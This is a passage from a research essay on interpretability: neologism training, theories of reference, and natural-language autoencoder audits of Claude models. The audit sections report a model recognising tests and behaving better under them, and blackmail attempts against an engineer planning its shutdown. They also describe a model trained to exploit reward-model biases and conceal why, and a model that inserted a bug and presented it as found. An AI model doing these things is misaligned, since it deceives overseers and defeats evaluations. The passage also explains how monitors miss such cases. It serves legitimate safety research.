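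In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found worse descriptions in larger models. They trained new words to stand for bad behaviour. Developers could use these words during training and then delete them so that users could not type them. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. Asked for its meaning 90 times, Qwen 3.6 27B answered "imbalance" 24 times and words like "risky", "careless" and "negligence" only three or four times each. Gemma 4 31B most often answered "understand" or "lied". OLMo 3.1 32B said "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained word. Yet with words trained this way for reckless advice, the models were at least 93% accurate at judging whether an answer was an example and which of two answers was the clearer example. They could recognise reckless advice but couldn't describe it, even though the word "reckless" describes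 it well.

How a new word is trained also affects whether it works as a name. In tests on two small Qwen models, words trained only through requests for "a [new word] answer" failed as names in 11 of 12 cases, because the models couldn't reliably use them to classify or compare examples. Words trained through questions about examples passed in 17 of 18 runs. The seven words in the follow-up were trained only through requests, so they may have worked more like commands than names.

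### "Give me a lack answer"

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, its response included "no", "lack" and "absence", along with a claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", a word whose meaning seems unrelated to a human reader but which has a similar effect on models.

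Not every strange noun has this effect, since asking for "a record answer" left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences. But "lack" may not be so alien, because a person who got this request might also guess that something should be missing from the answer. The more intuitive synonym "statement" worked better, averaging 7 sentences.

Many of the other odd synonyms can be explained more simply by the vectors the new words started with. The vector for the "like" word started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". A strange synonym may therefore be left over from the start of training and tell us nothing about how the model categorizes things.

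### Combining new words

One of the main reasons for coining the new words was to combine them. When Hewitt and colleagues put two of them in one prompt, the average score was 52%. Training with more varied prompts raised the score to 76%, but it fell to 54% when they also limited the length of the new vectors.

They also trained three words together, for answers that are short, contain more numbers, and are assigned a higher probability by Gemini than a reference answer. When they asked for all three qualities at once, 39% of the answers were short, 47% had more numbers and 67% were more probable. With five examples in the prompt instead of the new words, the figures were 40%, 87% and 24%. The new words therefore helped most with the third quality, which has no everyday name. It can be defined exactly in English, but people who know the definition still couldn't tell which of two answers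 Gemini would assign a higher probability.

Words trained separately can interfere with each other. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The second word scored 69% on its own but 23% when they used both words.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, had more success with words for skills, each made of 20 vectors. They trained each word on tasks that combined its skill with others. Two separately trained words for operations on digits then worked together, and did better than prompts with up to 200 examples. Another pair, for two forms of argument, let a small Llama model write short texts that usually contained both forms. New words can therefore work together without being trained together,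 provided each was trained on tasks that combine skills.

### Reference without a definition

So far the words have mainly helped models. To see what a coined word might give a human reader, we can separate what the word refers to from what people know about it. University of Washington's *Kripke* explains that Saul Kripke accused earlier philosophers of conflating the two. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asked us to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel took the credit. People who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, not Schmidt. On Kripke's account, someone gave Gödel his name and others passed it on, so the name doesn't depend on a description that fits him. Michael Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, adds that many later encounters with the bearer also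 tie a name to it.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could.

People can therefore coin a word without being able to define it. Someone could introduce "goodₘ" as a name for whatever Gemma rates highly in an answer, investigate it for years, and find that their first ideas about it were wrong. Gemma's ratings would determine which answers are goodₘ, as Putnam's experts determine which trees are elms. But a botanist can usually explain how to recognise an elm, while a model may be unable to explain its word. Gödel also existed before he had a name, whereas training finds a vector that produces certain behaviour, and this vector need not correspond to any concept the model already had.

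Another debate is about things too fine-grained for any existing word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that the information we get from perception is not yet conceptual. One reason for thinking so is that people can distinguish more shades of colour than they have colour concepts for. *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes John McDowell's reply that we can express a concept exactly as fine as the experience by saying "that shade" with a sample in view. Similarly, researchers looking at the texts that activate a nameless feature could think of it as "that pattern".

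Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, defends McDowell's reply but reports that it is widely considered inadequate. Sean Kelly, for example, objects that people can often tell two similar shades apart side by side but can't recognise either later. If having a concept means being able to apply it again, then "that shade" doesn't express one. This is a serious problem for features, because someone who has read twenty excerpts might think "that pattern" and still have no idea whether the next excerpt fits.

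People can still use a coined word after the sample is gone, but the word doesn't help them tell what it names from similar things. For example, customers can use a paint manufacturer's code to reorder the right shade years later, even if they couldn't pick it out from similar shades on a colour chart.

### From a name to understanding

A coined word may name a concept without explaining it. People could request goodₘ answers without knowing what makes them good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and they present the new word as only a first step.

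People would then learn the word through examples and use, as they learn many technical terms. A chess beginner hears that a knight is "pinned" and sees that moving it would expose the queen. After more games, the beginner starts to notice pins unprompted and learns when it is safe to ignore one. A shared name makes this easier, because people can collect examples under it and correct each other. A label like 34M/31164353 could in principle serve as that name, but it would be hard to use in conversation.

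Another advantage of words for models is that people can experiment with them. Park and colleagues used their new word to ask for answers that were suited to children, "not" suited to children, and "anti" suited to children, and the explanations became steadily more technical. Trying such variations could teach people where a concept's limits are, even if nobody can state them.

This is a plausible account of how understanding could grow, but these experiments measured how the words affected models and did not test the account on people. The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concept from examples is still the AlphaZero study, which gave the players no names for the concepts. A direct test would give one group of readers examples with a new word, another group the same examples without it, and a third group an English paraphrase. All three groups would then predict the model's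 answers to new prompts.

### If a paraphrase exists, was the word necessary?

For five of the seven kinds of answer in the follow-up, the longer description worked about as well as the new word or better. The researchers had produced the training answers with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," so it was clear from the start that these ideas could be expressed without new words.

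Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five topics from a benchmark called AxBench, such as islands and payments. The words scored 1.79 out of 2 on average, and plain English prompts scored 1.82. Park and colleagues found that an English instruction worked as well as their new word for short answers (95% each) and better for child-friendly answers (86% to 69%). Gemma 2B's trouble with length is an exception to this pattern, but the English request was clear, so the problem was the model's ability rather than a missing word.

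These experiments therefore can't show that existing vocabulary is inadequate. To show that, researchers would need a word for something they couldn't already describe, and strong evidence that no paraphrase has the same effect. A model's failure to supply a paraphrase wouldn't be enough, because some models also failed to describe reckless advice, which ordinary words can describe.

A word can be useful even if it can be paraphrased perfectly. "Doomscrolling", for example, is easy to explain in a sentence, but the word is still handy. For models, a word can even work better than its definition. Berthon and colleagues tested several open models on XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The models were more accurate when the prompt included the name "XOR" than when it included this definition. With the much rarer "XNOR", which gives the opposite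 result, neither the name nor the definition helped. The name "XOR" probably worked better because it appeared in many relevant training texts. Human readers haven't seen a newly coined word before, so at first they would probably learn more from the paraphrase.

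## An audit that relied on verbal descriptions: Claude Opus 4.6

Developers already use descriptions of activations to investigate models before release. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. In a simulated company, the model learns that the engineer, Kyle, plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA text for its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If the model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested, the result is poor evidence of how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

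### Measuring an unspoken suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grading model decided whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grading model. A second grader recorded whether the model had written that it suspected a test.

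They applied this to seven alignment tests, nine capability tests and several samples of real use. Anthropic highlights some of the results:

| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% |
| conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

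The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The 4% comes from two of 50 sessions, and people were designing evaluations in both.

These rates depend heavily on the number of tokens. If a fraction $p$ of all descriptions refer to a test, and they do so independently, a transcript counts as aware with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}.$$

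A rate of 26% then requires only $p \approx 0.6\%$, and a rate of 4% only $p \approx 0.08\%$. Descriptions from the same transcript are unlikely to be independent, but the formula shows how much a few stray ones can affect the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA descriptions showed it. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss one sentence in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

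The researchers couldn't observe the model's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the rate changed when it should. For eleven tests, they had Claude rewrite the user's prompts to be more realistic. For example, one exam question gave measurements of a chemical compound and four lettered answers. In the new version, someone has just made the compound in the lab and asks which of the four it is. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within the noise.

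They also steered the model using the difference between its activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and for a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this vector raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This check is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer might have described the added vector whether or not the model used it.

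Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They argue that the question would prompt the model to reason afresh about the whole transcript, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### A belief, or a reaction to the format?

Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks reveal some state that differs between tests and real use, but they argue that it doesn't have to be a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more active on tests, and would also weaken when someone rewrites an exam question as a casual message.

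Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness fit this reading well, such as "This is a safety evaluation context", which describes the situation as a test. But "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions) also counted. It is possible to recognise a test's format without believing that the test is happening now, as a student does when practising with old exam papers.

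The suspicion could even come from the verbalizer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge can make its own inferences. If an activation represents a bug report for a well-known software package, the verbalizer might add that such reports are typical of SWE-bench. The researchers expect this to be limited because the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole transcript.

To tell a belief from a reaction to the format, researchers would need prompts whose format is misleading. A student who pastes a multiple-choice homework question into a chat is a real user with a benchmark-like prompt. A test could instead use natural-looking emails with one clue, such as a company the model knows to be fictional. A state that tracks the format should be active for the homework and inactive for the emails. A belief should show the opposite pattern, if the model notices the clue and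 takes the student for a real user. The existing data include one comparison of this kind. Real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards can look much like alignment tests, yet the rate for them was low. Hostile content alone therefore doesn't explain the results, but formatting still might.

Researchers can also study what the state does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers removed 28 J-lens vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test, including those for "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "testing". The model then said the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. It still declined in most cases, giving ethical reasons, but its good behaviour had evidently depended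 partly on these vectors. We can't tell from this experiment what the vectors stand for, because the list mixes words for fiction with words for testing. Removing each group separately would be more informative.

The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to trust a test. If a state is common in tests, rare in real use and makes the model behave better, the test results are too favourable whatever the state represents. The difference does matter for fixing the test, because rewriting the prompts should be enough if the state tracks formatting, but not if it reflects an inference from the plot that nobody would come across an affair and a shutdown plan so conveniently. It also affects what auditors can fairly tell the public, since "the model hid its belief that this was a test" is a much more serious finding than "the model recognised an exam format".

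### Tracing odd behaviour to its source

Researchers also used NLAs to make claims that they could check outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who got an answer in Russian had mentioned vodka. The NLA texts referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the NLA texts referred to that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

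The model seemed to be checking for signs of the user's native language. It would learn to do that if some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. The evidence for this explanation is the faulty data, since the descriptions only suggested it. Retraining the model without these data would be a stronger test.

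Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an auditing game with a known answer, in which the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Part of its training data described an invented academic paper listing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training. Some preferences were harmless, such as one for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as one against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

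An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time, and those without NLAs won less than 3%. A typical winning agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA texts for the response and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias. SAEs had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the behaviours.

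This is a real advantage, but it depended on some help. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer included individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but favours agents that have such evidence. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing.

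Repeating the investigation would not be enough to make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of ten succeeded, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

### How oversight by description can fail

The most obvious failure is having no words for what matters. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitors look for categories people can specify, such as deception, manipulation or power seeking. If a model's harmful behaviour depends on a distinction outside these categories, nobody will have set up a monitor to detect it. In practice, a simpler failure is probably more common, where words for the state exist but the monitor never produces them because it reads the wrong layer or the wrong tokens.

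One description can also fit several states. The label "deception" might fit one feature for lies in novels, another for news about fraud and a third for the model's own intention to mislead. As with the 101 features labelled "plural nouns", the label doesn't identify the feature an overseer needs. In the audit of Opus 4.6, when the model silently overrode the rigged tool's sum, the NLA text referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. That text could describe a plan to deceive or only awareness of the discrepancy. The researchers judged that it was awareness, because the texts for earlier tokens didn't mention deception.

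Finally, a fluent description can be wrong. People can check its claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no similar record for checking its claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the error rate for the claims people can check and treating it as a minimum for the others. That is a sensible starting assumption, though the error rate for the others could be lower. They also object to the usual advice to confirm every description by other means. This is possible for ordinary behaviour, but there may be nothing to compare a description with when it concerns a production model's hidden aims, which the tool is supposed to reveal.

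These failures compound. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor produces any description of the relevant state, and $m$ the share of those descriptions that are wrong. If the monitor catches a case only when it has a correct description, its miss rate is

$$1 - c\,(1 - m).$$

With the invented numbers $c = 80\%$ and $m = 25\%$, the monitor catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases and misses 40%. Even if none of its descriptions were wrong, it would still miss 20%. Researchers who tested it only on states it describes would measure a miss rate of 25% instead of the actual 40%.

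Ambiguous descriptions add false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are dangerous, and the alarming description also fits 1% of the harmless ones. If the monitor catches 600 of the dangerous conversations, it also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 18 is correct.

### Safeguards that need no description

A second monitor helps if it catches cases the first one misses. In the example, catching half of those cases would cut the miss rate from 40% to 20%. Several safeguards don't use descriptions of internal states, so they are unlikely to fail in all the same ways as monitors that do.

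One is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly. Researchers collect transcripts in which the model did something and others in which it didn't, and find a direction $w$ and a threshold $t$ such that

$$w \cdot h > t$$

for most activations $h$ from the first group and few from the second. Nobody has to interpret $w$. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from an interpretability company, applies this idea to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time.

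Probes also take little compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. A probe needs only one multiplication for each entry of the activation. People still have to recognise reward hacking to label the examples, so a probe avoids the need to describe the model's internal state but not its behaviour. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as a type of task. A signal that accompanies cheating doesn't establish that the model "knows" it is cheating, and neither does an NLA text.

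Auditors can also change a model's internal state and watch what the model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When interpretability researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Auditors can conclude from this that the original score understated the model's misaligned behaviour, even if the vector actually stands for fiction or formatting. They still need to rule out that the subtraction simply damages the model, for example by subtracting random vectors of the same size.

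A third possibility is to set alarms on features that have only a bare name and no label. An alarm could go off when, say, a feature that is almost never active in ordinary use becomes strongly active just before the model deletes files. A reviewer would then read the transcript and decide what to do. Pierucci and colleagues don't report building such an alarm, and false alarms would be a serious problem. If a dictionary had a million features and each set off a false alarm in one conversation in a million, there would be an average of one per conversation. Researchers could reduce the number by watching only features that experiments have linked to risky actions.

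### Current practice

Anthropic has also used the J-lens in its alignment evaluations. In one case from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its answer, while the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Researchers selected these examples, however, and the paper cautions that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not appear in the J-space.

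Descriptions are worth producing only if they reveal more than the transcript does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input would probably do well on the tasks they used to track the NLAs' progress. Bazzani and Mossing's results support this, since Claude Opus 4.8 did so well from the documents alone. The language switching is better evidence that NLAs are useful, because its cause was in the training data and little in the prompts suggested it. For evaluation awareness, researchers could give another model only the transcripts and have it predict which ones will count as aware. If it predicted them as well as a second run of the NLA does, the descriptions would add little to the transcripts.

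The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives one reason they could degrade. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore catch less, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now gives less priority to fully explaining how models work and more to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for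 misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. NLAs can't yet do this job alone, because Anthropic considers them too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers try to confirm what the NLAs' texts suggest by other methods before fully trusting it.
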